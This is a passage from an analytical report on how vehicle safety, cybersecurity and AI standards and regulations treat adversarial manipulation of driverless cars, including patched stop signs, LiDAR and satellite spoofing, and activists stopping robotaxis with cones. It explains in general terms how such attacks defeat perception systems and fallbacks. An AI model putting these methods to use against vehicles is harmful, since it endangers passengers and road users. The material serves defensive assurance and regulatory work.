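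These ratings are an illustration, since ISO 26262 deals with faults and the taxi has none. ISO 21448 leaves exposure out of the first step. According to Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm, a hazard needs further assessment if it could injure someone and people can't generally control it. In their example, a hands-off driving function switches on when it shouldn't. The fault analysis rated this QM because the driver remains responsible for the car, but the SOTIF analysis still found a hazard rated S2 and C2.

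In the next step, the developer chooses a criterion for acceptable risk, such as the system being at least as safe as the one it replaces, and turns it into measurable targets for simulation and road tests. The system must meet those targets with statistical confidence within its operational design domain (ODD), so the manufacturer again needs to know how common patched signs will be.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets out a method of threat analysis. The analyst identifies what an attacker could damage, the harm that would follow, and the attack paths that lead to it. The analyst then rates the impact of the harm and the feasibility of each path, and combines the two into a risk value. Impact covers injuries as well as financial, operational and privacy damage. The standard defines attack feasibility as the "ease of successfully carrying out the corresponding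 set of actions".

Analysts commonly rate feasibility by how much time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs. The illustrative ratings in this table show how much the two scales can differ for the same sign.

| Situation | Exposure | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Snow covers part of a stop sign | Medium or high in a snowy city | Not applicable |
| A patch could defeat this taxi, but nobody has designed one | Very low | Low, because the attacker needs expertise, time and access to a taxi |
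| Someone publishes a working patch | Very low | High, because anyone can print it and reach a sign |
| People put up copies at many junctions | Rises as they spread | High |

The third row matters most. Publication changes neither the taxi nor the roads, so a manufacturer that rates risk by exposure has no reason to act until copies of the patch appear, whereas one that rates it by feasibility has to act as soon as it learns of the patch. A feasibility rating also suits attacks in which the attacker chooses the time and place, because it doesn't depend on an average over all journeys.

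However, feasibility does not measure motive. An easy attack may never happen because nobody gains from it, while someone determined to harm a particular passenger may accept months of work. The rating also depends on what the analyst believes attackers know. Most attack combinations failed on the four production cars described earlier, which would support a low rating for a published pattern on an untested car, but that rating would be badly wrong for the one car that proved vulnerable.

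### Where the vehicle ends

An analyst rating the patch under ISO/SAE 21434 must first decide whether it belongs in the analysis. The standard applies to electrical and electronic systems in series-production vehicles, "including their components and interfaces". A stop sign is none of these, but the camera that films it is a component, and an attack path can presumably begin outside the vehicle, as it does with a malicious radio message.

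The method starts from assets, which are things of value with security properties that an attacker can compromise. The camera image is an obvious candidate, and the relevant property is integrity, meaning that nobody has tampered with the data. But when an attacker sticks a patch on a stop sign, the image accurately shows a stop sign with a patch on it, and nobody has altered the data between the camera and the detector. An analyst could therefore conclude that nothing has lost its integrity.

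The detector's output is a better choice of asset. If the analyst lists "correct recognition of stop signs" as an asset, the patch counts as an attack path. The standard's scope allows this but doesn't clearly require it. Laser spoofing is a simpler case because the LiDAR records points that don't exist, so the sensor data themselves are false.

### The threat list in UN Regulation 155

ISO/SAE 21434 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 is binding in the countries that apply it, where a manufacturer can't get a new vehicle type approved without meeting its requirements. The consolidated text from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", a phrase that could exclude a patch on a sign. But it defines a threat much more broadly, as any potential cause of an unwanted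 incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person.

The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" and protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies. The assessment must consider every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5, "as well as any other relevant risk". Altered signs and road markings are not on the list, but several entries concern satellite signals and sensors.

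| Entry in the threat list | Closest attack | Does it cover a patched sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing of messages by impersonation, with GNSS messages as an example | False satellite navigation signals | Only if a sign counts as a message |
| Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source | Forged messages from other vehicles | Arguable, but the entry concerns communication channels |
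| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR | Doubtful, because the patch doesn't interfere with the camera |
| Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor | A magnet held near a gearbox sensor | Arguable, but the entry concerns physical manipulation of systems |

The magnet, UNECE's own example, is the best argument for including the patch because it leaves the gearbox sensor intact and changes only what the sensor measures, much as a patch changes what a camera films. However, someone has to bring the magnet to the vehicle, while the sign stands at a public junction.

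Each entry comes with a protective measure, but some of these measures are poorly suited to physical attacks. For spoofed messages, the vehicle must verify authenticity and integrity, which it cannot do for a painted sheet of metal. For interference with sensors, the listed measure is to apply security controls to systems with remote access, which would not stop a laser. If a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another appropriate one, such as pulse fingerprinting for a LiDAR. For falsified driving data, the regulation's suggested measure is to compare several sources of information, which would also help against many sensor attacks.

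At a UN working group in January 2023, an expert from SAE International, the engineering society, objected to naming satellite navigation (GNSS) as an example of spoofed messages. According to GlobalAutoRegs, he accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good solution but argued that the example should wait until production vehicles widely used it, because authorities might otherwise interpret the list as a restriction on design. Contracting parties later adopted an amendment to the spoofing examples by 35 votes to none, GlobalAutoRegs records. The amendment took effect in January 2024, and the list still includes GNSS.

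His concern was reasonable, because even Galileo's authentication does not rule out a false position. To deal with the risk properly, a manufacturer would also need to check the position against the vehicle's other sensors.

An authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer did not consider a listed threat, such as satellite spoofing. Patches are not listed, so the authority would first have to decide that they are a relevant risk. There is a strong case that they are, because researchers have published such attacks since 2017 and two patterns worked on a commercially available car. Even then, the regulation requires only proportionate protection, so a manufacturer could document the risk, rate it low and do little about it.

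The authority might not test that judgement, because it checks the protective measures on a sample of risks, focusing on those the manufacturer rates as high. If the manufacturer gives patches a low rating, the authority is less likely to test the protections against them. If national authorities interpret the requirements differently, the responsible UN working party can settle the matter with a common interpretation.

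Once a vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer must monitor it for attacks, keep data that allow an investigation, and report at least once a year. A failure at a patched sign will appear in these reports only if the manufacturer classifies it as a cyber-attack. The United Kingdom proposed further changes to the threat list in April 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises them as covering spoofed messages, malicious code and unauthorised access, so they probably won't settle the question of road signs.

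### A competent and careful driver

Connected Automated Driving reports that the new UN rules on automated driving require the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would recognise a stop sign with a patch on it and stop. A taxi that does not stop fails this standard, whether the cause was snow, a club sticker or a designed pattern.

This is the best argument for making a manufacturer deal with the patch, but it has limits. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the GTR's goal as preventing reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries. A manufacturer might argue that nobody could foresee a particular pattern. The article also describes the GTR's treatment of cybersecurity as consistent with Regulation 155, so a manufacturer could point to its approval under that regulation and leave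 attacks out of its argument for safe driving, even if the security assessment never considered signs.

The authority can challenge this. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of the rules. The manufacturer has to identify hazards, reduce them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The authority may require demonstrations, audits or additional tests. For example, it could ask to watch the taxi approach a row of altered signs on a test track. That would show whether the taxi resists known patterns, but not whether it resists a pattern designed specifically to fool it.

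Which security incidents manufacturers should report is still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to replace "safety-relevant ECU compromised" with "any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (electronic control unit). The old wording would have excluded an adversarial patch, which never compromises a control unit. The new wording might include it, because a patch can threaten the function of the unit that recognises signs. The rules also require a data recorder, which could help investigators establish what the vehicle had detected before a crash.

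The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, which is already binding, requires the manufacturer to show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios" throughout its lifetime. It groups these scenarios as nominal, critical or failure. A road sign altered with a patch involves no failure and is hardly nominal, so it would have to count as a critical scenario, for which the typical example is weather.

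### Standards for AI and for safety cases

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), seems at first to cover a patched stop sign better than the older safety standards do. The specification covers dangerous behaviour caused by errors or "output insufficiencies" of AI elements. A detector that misses the sign produces an insufficient output, whoever put the patch there.

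However, the specification leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which it extends. A team that excludes attacks from its SOTIF analysis will therefore probably derive no requirement for the detector to resist them. In the preview of the specification, ISO lists related publications on AI safety but not the security standard ISO/SAE 21434. The specification's chapters on training data, testing and monitoring in service could still help a manufacturer that has already decided to address patches. For example, a developer could include stickers when defining the range of inputs that the detector must handle.

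UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, centres on the safety case. It gives the manufacturer long lists of topics to consider, which prompt more thought about unusual surroundings than a fixed set of tests would. It also calls for a security plan but leaves the technical details to other standards. An assessor using UL 4600 can ask why a safety case omits altered signs, but the standard sets no required success rate against them.

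### What is law and what is not

A manufacturer can ignore a voluntary standard, although that may be hard to defend in court after an accident. Voluntary standards also influence how authorities apply the law. Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to employ staff with knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and a footnote gives ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and the forerunner of ISO 21448 as examples.

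Several of these documents may soon change. ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to the "to be revised" stage in February 2026, and ISO 21448 is at the same stage. The British standards catalogue lists ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), as current but under review.

| Document | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Published June 2022, to be revised |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Voluntary | Published August 2021, under review |
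| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Published December 2024, to be revised |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Third edition, 2023 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Binding in countries that apply it | Latest amendment in force since January 2025 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding in the EU | In force |
| UN global technical regulation on automated driving | Binding only through national law | Adopted June 2026 |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | None yet | Draft, with adoption possible from late January 2027 |

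The revisions of the two ISO safety documents could settle who is responsible for a patched sign. A sentence in ISO 21448 saying whether "cybersecurity threats" include physical changes to the surroundings would remove much of the doubt.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. A patch designed to hide a stop sign meets that description, and the article doesn't depend on whether the attacker touched the vehicle's electronics.

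But Article 15 does not apply directly to the taxi. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products with their own approval laws, such as motor vehicles and civil aircraft, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new detailed rules on AI under the vehicle and aviation laws. It could use those rules to add a requirement on adversarial examples to vehicle approval. Until it does, a taxi manufacturer has to follow the existing vehicle rules, which don't mention adversarial examples as explicitly.

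### Aviation

A camera-based landing aid could misread altered runway markings much as an automated vehicle could misread an altered stop sign. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists or works with a human crew. The guidance centres on learning assurance, which is structured evidence that developers built and tested a learned component so that it performs as required. The evidence covers the choice of data, the training, and tests of how the finished model behaves in its intended operating conditions.

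Under EASA's guidance, applicants should also identify information-security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. The guidance therefore covers both the quality of the model and attacks on it, whereas a car manufacturer has to combine several standards. It is not law. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, partly in response to the AI Act.

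Separate EU rules on information security, known as Part-IS, became binding in stages in October 2025 and February 2026. They require aircraft designers, airlines, airport operators and other aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect flight safety. Part-IS may cover altered runway markings no better than Regulation 155 covers altered signs, because paint on a runway is not an information system. But unlike stop signs, which anyone can walk up to, runways have controlled access and airport operators inspect them regularly.

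SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been writing a joint standard on machine learning in aircraft, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It describes a development process that applicants could use to support certification. The standard was still a draft in 2025.

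## Whether manipulation can be handled within operational-domain assurance

A manufacturer has to decide who is responsible for a patched stop sign, and what evidence will count, before the standards settle the matter. Researchers and regulators favour four approaches. The manufacturer can leave attacks to its security engineers, test the physical effect as one more condition in the operational design domain (ODD), whatever caused it, make a single argument for safety and security, or require the vehicle to withstand every change within a defined set.

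### Four approaches and who supports them

ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from the safety analysis. Security engineers address them with security assurance cases, which present evidence that a product is acceptably secure. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) studies how companies, including car makers, can build such cases. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues make a similar division by assigning failures in bad weather to functional testing, which does not evaluate attacks.

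Security engineers are used to opponents who adapt, which helps here, but they can protect only against threats to the requirements they know they are responsible for. The same thesis examines whether a machine-learning classifier can help identify security-related requirements. A requirement such as "Detect stop signs from 30 metres" contains no security terms, so a classifier or a busy engineer could easily leave it with the safety team.

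The operational design domain (ODD) approach deliberately makes defaced signs the safety team's responsibility. In Abbaspour and colleagues' description of ISO 21448, a hazard arises when a weakness in the system meets a triggering condition within the ODD. A defaced sign or a lost satellite position can be such a condition, whether snow, a vandal or an attacker caused it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a process for producing safety evidence while a team develops a learned component, with ready-made patterns for the safety argument. AMLAS suits the ODD approach because a team that adds defaced signs to the component's operating conditions can use the same process for them as for rain.

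Some people want a single argument to cover both safety and security, sometimes called a security-informed safety case. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) breaks down a top-level claim about an experimental vehicle into claims about its parts, including the machine-learning model, and covers tests of that model in benign and adversarial environments. A joint argument needs a stated attacker model. For a stop sign, the model might be an attacker who owns a car of the same type, can reach any sign and can print a patch up to 20 centimetres wide, but can't alter the map.

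*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", which reviewers use to look for reasons an argument might fail. A reviewer could object that an attacker might use a projector instead of a patch. The manufacturer would then have to add evidence or narrow the claim.

California now requires something close to a joint argument. Under the state Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, the *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer that wants to deploy driverless cars must describe a safety case that covers functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The department explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that manufacturers must state which standards and methods they used because no single overarching standard exists for automated driving.

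A manufacturer could still write five separate chapters and leave the patched sign out of all of them. A California DMV draft (2025) defined cyber security with the same phrase about "electrical or electronic components" that causes doubt in UN Regulation 155. The sign fits more naturally in the AI safety chapter, which the department says concerns risks unique to machine learning. But the provision that lists the five areas doesn't require an attacker model, and without one a reviewer can't tell which attacks the argument covers.

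Theorists such as Hanneke and Shaeiri and developers of certified defences take the strictest approach. They judge a system by how it performs under the worst change within a set that someone must define in advance.

### Graffiti and an optimised patch

Ordinary graffiti is the easiest case, because the safety team can sample damaged signs the same way it samples snowy ones, and there is no opponent for a security engineer to analyse. A certificate would be stricter than necessary, and it would also fail on a sign that someone had painted over completely. A vehicle can handle such a sign only by using a map or by stopping at blank octagons.

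Optimised patches expose a weakness in how an ODD describes operating conditions. A manufacturer might state that its vehicle can handle signs that are up to 20% covered, and test this with stickers, leaves and mud. An optimised patch that covers 20% of a sign also fits the description, but the measured failure rate applies only to everyday coverings. Adding more categories to the ODD, such as "covered by a printed pattern", doesn't help, because each category still contains far more patterns than anyone can test.

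Testing with published patches is still worthwhile, because it would have shown one of the four production car makers in the earlier tests that two known patterns hid stop signs from its car. For unpublished patterns, the manufacturer needs either a certificate that covers patches up to a stated size or a team to attack its detector. A joint argument can use both and state the limits of each. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite Burton's similar conclusion that no single form of evidence is enough to assure machine learning.

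### LiDAR and satellite spoofing

Security engineering is better suited to roadside laser attacks, because pulse fingerprinting and timing randomisation protect the sensor itself. But one attack defeated a LiDAR's fingerprinting by adapting to it, so the manufacturer also has to know what the vehicle does when the protection fails.

A safety team can test this by deleting LiDAR points in a simulation, but it has to choose which points to delete and when. Suppose it deletes a random ten-degree sector for one random second of a one-minute drive. The deletion has about a one-in-36 chance of covering a particular pedestrian and a one-in-60 chance of falling in the second that matters for braking. Only about one run in 2,200 would reproduce what an attacker does every time. The team therefore has to choose the worst moment deliberately, which turns its ODD test into an attack test.

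Worst-case robustness is impossible for LiDAR alone if the attacker can remove all of a pedestrian's points. The remaining scan can be identical to one of open space, and no detector can give different answers for identical scans. The robustness requirement therefore has to apply to the whole vehicle, including its cameras and its decision to slow down.

Area-wide satellite spoofing suits ODD testing much better, provided it is aimed at drones or missiles and not at the taxi, because the false positions then aren't chosen to mislead the taxi's filter. A signal that suddenly places the vehicle at an airport is far outside the filter's outlier limit, so the vehicle in effect loses satellite positioning, as it does in a tunnel, but for longer. Most of the Gulf incidents lasted three to four hours, so a manufacturer should test for hours without satellites. Testing against someone who follows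 a particular taxi and shifts its apparent position by centimetres needs an attacker model.

| Case | Separate security work | Condition in the ODD | Joint argument | Worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graffiti | Adds little | Works if the test includes enough damaged signs | Works with the same tests | Stricter than necessary; fails if paint covers the sign |
| Optimised patch | Works only if the team counts the sign as an attack path | Covers known patterns only | Works if the attacker model is right | Works up to the certified size |
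| Roadside LiDAR spoofer | Protects the sensor, until an attacker adapts | Covers lost data, but random tests miss the worst moment | Can combine sensor protection with other sensors and slower driving | Impossible for LiDAR alone |
| Area-wide satellite spoofing | Helps to detect false signals but can't restore real ones | Works if tests last long enough | Can also cover a whole fleet stopping at once | Possible, with a limit on position error in metres |

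The joint argument does best in the table partly because it uses evidence from the other columns. It adds a single team responsible for the whole chain, from the printed patch to the braking distance, and it states the assumptions about the attacker so that a reviewer can challenge them. It is also the easiest of the four to do badly, since a manufacturer can choose a weak attacker and then prove that the vehicle resists it.

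### Leaving the ODD

Some attacks will exceed what a vehicle can handle under any of these approaches. The usual fallback is to treat the situation as outside the ODD and seek a minimal risk condition. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside the ODD.

This fallback works only if the vehicle detects the manipulation. A manufacturer could exclude signs with adversarial patches from the ODD, but the vehicle would have to detect the patch to determine that it had left the ODD, and if it could do so reliably, there would be little need for the exclusion.

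An attacker can also deceive the ODD check. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that the perception software that detects objects also monitors ODD conditions, such as the quality of lane markings. If it misjudges them, a hands-off driving function may switch on where the driver needs to steer. They propose making activation difficult and comparing different kinds of sensor. Without these measures, an attacker who projects clean lane lines onto a worn road might keep such a function active where it should hand over to the driver.

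An exclusion is more useful once someone has discovered the manipulation. For example, an operator can keep its taxis away from a junction until a crew has cleaned the altered sign there. In California, emergency officials can also tell a manufacturer to direct its fleet away from an area.

A vehicle can cause a crash by reacting to a false alarm. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a centre divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), NHTSA found that a diagnostic check could mistake a tiny rounding error for a mismatch in the vehicle's position. The driving system shut down, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. Nobody had attacked the vehicle, but a false satellite signal could trigger a similar check. A manufacturer therefore has to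 show that the vehicle can keep steering while it stops.

Even a smooth stop has a cost. Let p be the probability that something is deceiving the sensors, D the expected harm of driving on if so, and S the harm of stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

pD > S, or p > S/D

If driving on while deceived is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping, the vehicle should stop once it estimates the probability of deception at more than 0.1%. An attacker can then stop the vehicle just by raising that estimate above 0.1%. A higher threshold would make this harder, but the vehicle would also drive on through more real deceptions. No threshold avoids both problems, though a manufacturer can reduce them with better checks or milder responses, such as slowing down first.

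S also depends on where the vehicle stops. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo taxi stood across a road in Austin, Texas, and temporarily blocked emergency crews heading to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it, according to Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026). When an automated vehicle stops itself, it usually has no information about whether an ambulance will soon need the road.

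### Taxis that people stopped on purpose

In summer 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise, a tactic Waymo called vandalism. The group called it "temporary traffic calming", as Stumpf (2023) reported in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*. A member told American media that the group had stopped about a dozen cars, and each one stayed put until somebody removed the cone, according to Phonandroid's *Des activistes paralysent des voitures autonomes avec des cônes de signalisation*.

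The sensors correctly detected an object on the car, so neither better perception nor a certificate against patches would have helped. The activists exploited the fallback, which is there for a good reason, since a car that drives off with something unexplained on its bonnet could injure someone. They needed no knowledge of the software. None of the optical or laser attacks described earlier is as cheap or as reliable at stopping a driverless car.

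In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and threatened its three passengers for six minutes while the car would not move because he was so close. The passengers called the police and Waymo's customer service, but the car drove on only when a crowd distracted the man, according to Futurism's *Protesters Have Figured Out They Can Block Waymos and Berate Their Passengers*. Stopping is meant to reduce risk, but it increased the risk to these passengers by keeping them near the man.

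A man in Denver boxed in Waymo taxis with his car and traffic cones and threw eggs at them. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that Waymo recorded about 30 incidents between the launch of its service there in September 2026 and late November, and sought charges in seven. The district attorney's office saw no crime because the eggs had caused no damage, although Waymo put its costs at about $2,000. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that the office later began collecting evidence of possible damage. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, it was still unclear on 3 December whether the man would be charged, even though the police had pictures of him and his car.

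One man accounted for roughly ten incidents a month in a fleet of just over 100 vehicles, and the rate could fall to almost nothing if he lost interest.

All these people had to come close to the car, where its cameras could film them. A laser or radio transmitter could stop a car from farther away, and false satellite signals could affect a whole district. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 suggests what could happen. Waymo taxis blocked streets when the traffic lights went out, and the company paused its service, according to The Independent's *Lyft and Uber drivers protest Waymo robotaxis as California considers further regulations*. The California State Assembly notes that the cars eventually completed their trips and that Waymo has since updated them to handle such outages.

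A manufacturer that tests its fallback one vehicle at a time would miss the danger of many vehicles stopping at once. Suppose 500 taxis stop simultaneously, each needs five minutes of help from a remote operator, and 20 operators are on duty. Clearing them all would take just over two hours, whereas a single stopped taxi would be cleared in five minutes.

### What the reports leave out

The California State Assembly reports that the DMV knew of such stops only from social media and the news. The new rules require manufacturers to report every "vehicle immobilization", meaning a stop in an active traffic lane after which a driverless vehicle needs a human driver, on the spot or remote, to continue. A taxi that resumes by itself once someone lifts the cone does not seem to count.

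Each report must give the speed limit, how long the vehicle stopped and any attempts to move it. It must also state whether the vehicle blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks, and whether several vehicles from the same manufacturer stopped at once. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, commented that these details appear intended to measure the effect on emergency crews, rail operators and other road users. They do that well, and the question about simultaneous stops could reveal an area-wide attack. But the listed details don't include the cause, so stops caused by a cone, a laser or a software fault could produce identical reports.

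Manufacturers must also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, if the braking exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and cuts the speed by at least 3 m/s. In the experiment described earlier, a projected pedestrian made a Tesla slow from 18 to 14 mph, a drop of only 1.8 m/s, which would be too small to report. Each report must name the type of object the vehicle perceived, which would be "pedestrian" for a phantom pedestrian. In a draft, California DMV (2025) asked manufacturers applying for deployment to describe everything that contributed to each braking event. The adopted version of that passage refers instead to a standard reporting template.

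The rules also require reports of system failures, but only when a test driver takes over in response. A driverless taxi that misses a patched sign produces no such report. If it doesn't crash or get stuck, the regulator may never learn of the error.

After a crash, investigators can use a recorder that stores information about the vehicle's sensors for the last 30 seconds. That is long enough to investigate a missed stop sign, if the stored data include the camera's images, but it may be too short for a slow attack on satellite positioning. A false position that drifts by 5 centimetres a second takes a minute to reach 3 metres, so the recording would not include the first half of the attack.

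### Logs that separate an attack from a failure

To recognise manipulation, an operator has to store what the sensors measured as well as what the software concluded. A camera image shows whether a sign carried a patch, and a stored LiDAR waveform can reveal pulses that the sensor never sent. Satellite signal strength and disagreement between satellite positioning and inertial sensors can expose a takeover of the satellite receiver. The vehicle also has to save these data even without a crash, for example whenever two sensors disagree or it brakes for an object that then vanishes.

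A fleet has another source of evidence, because many vehicles pass the same place. If the map contains a stop sign that a taxi doesn't detect, the taxi can log the mismatch, even if it stops because of the map. Suppose the fleet passes 100,000 signs a day and misses one in 1,000 by chance. Two consecutive taxis would then miss the same sign about once every ten days, and three would do so about once in 27 years. Raising an alarm after three consecutive misses would therefore expose a stickered sign quickly, with hardly any false alarms.

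The low false alarm rate depends on misses being independent. Low sun or an overgrown branch could also cause three misses in a row, but a person who looks at the pictures can tell these causes from manipulation, and somebody has to trim the branch anyway. The method fails against a projector that targets a single taxi, because the next taxi detects a normal sign. It also can't help with temporary signs that aren't on the map.

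*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) suggests that operators continuously estimate the key parameters of its reliability model and update the assurance case, instead of treating it as finished at approval. For a sign detector, one such parameter could be the share of damaged signs in each city. If that share rises above the tested range, the operator has a reason to retrain the detector or withdraw from an area before anyone is hurt.

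### How long a correction takes

Waymo's trouble with motorway roadworks shows that a known failure can take a long time to correct. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company paused motorway trips in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the trips in July. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone in California on 5 November, and that another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day.

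On 11 November, nearly six months after the incidents of May, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The department pointed out that the new incidents came after corrective actions for the earlier ones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An attacker using an adversarial patch might study a software update and change the patch to defeat it, which construction crews don't do with their cones.

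The ban also shows that a regulator can act faster than a software team by shrinking the ODD. The 2026 rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, area, road types, weather conditions or hours of operation, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit. Restricting a fleet would be a sensible response to a series of attacks that a manufacturer can't yet prevent, but the possibility also gives opponents of driverless cars a reason to cause incidents. The Safe Street Rebel member said the group wanted the cars off city streets or severely limited, and a restriction imposed after a series of blocked roads would achieve that.

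### Why an empty log proves little

A manufacturer may argue that its vehicles have driven millions of miles without a recorded attack. How much this is worth depends on how likely an attack was to enter the record. Suppose a vehicle saves usable data in half of all attacks, someone examines half of those data, and that person recognises the manipulation one time in five. Each attack then has a 5% chance of being counted, and the chance that n attacks leave no record is

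(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

After 20 attacks, the manufacturer's log would still have a 36% chance of being empty. It would take 59 attacks to bring that chance below 5%. With better cameras, more storage and trained investigators, an empty log would be much stronger evidence that no attacks had occurred, so a regulator should ask how the manufacturer looked for attacks before accepting that it found none.

Companies don't always share what they do record. Waymo vans were attacked at least 21 times in the Phoenix area in 2018, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Self-Driving Vans Were Attacked at Least 21 Times in 2018*, which draws on police reports obtained by the New York Times. In several cases, the company's drivers asked the police not to prosecute or the company declined to hand over its video. Waymo denied that it wanted to avoid bad publicity and said it reported incidents that it considered dangerous.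 These attacks were obvious, because people threw stones, slashed tyres and waved a pistol in front of a person sitting in the van. If a patch made an empty taxi roll past a stop sign at night, the incident would probably go unreported because nobody would be in the taxi to call the police.
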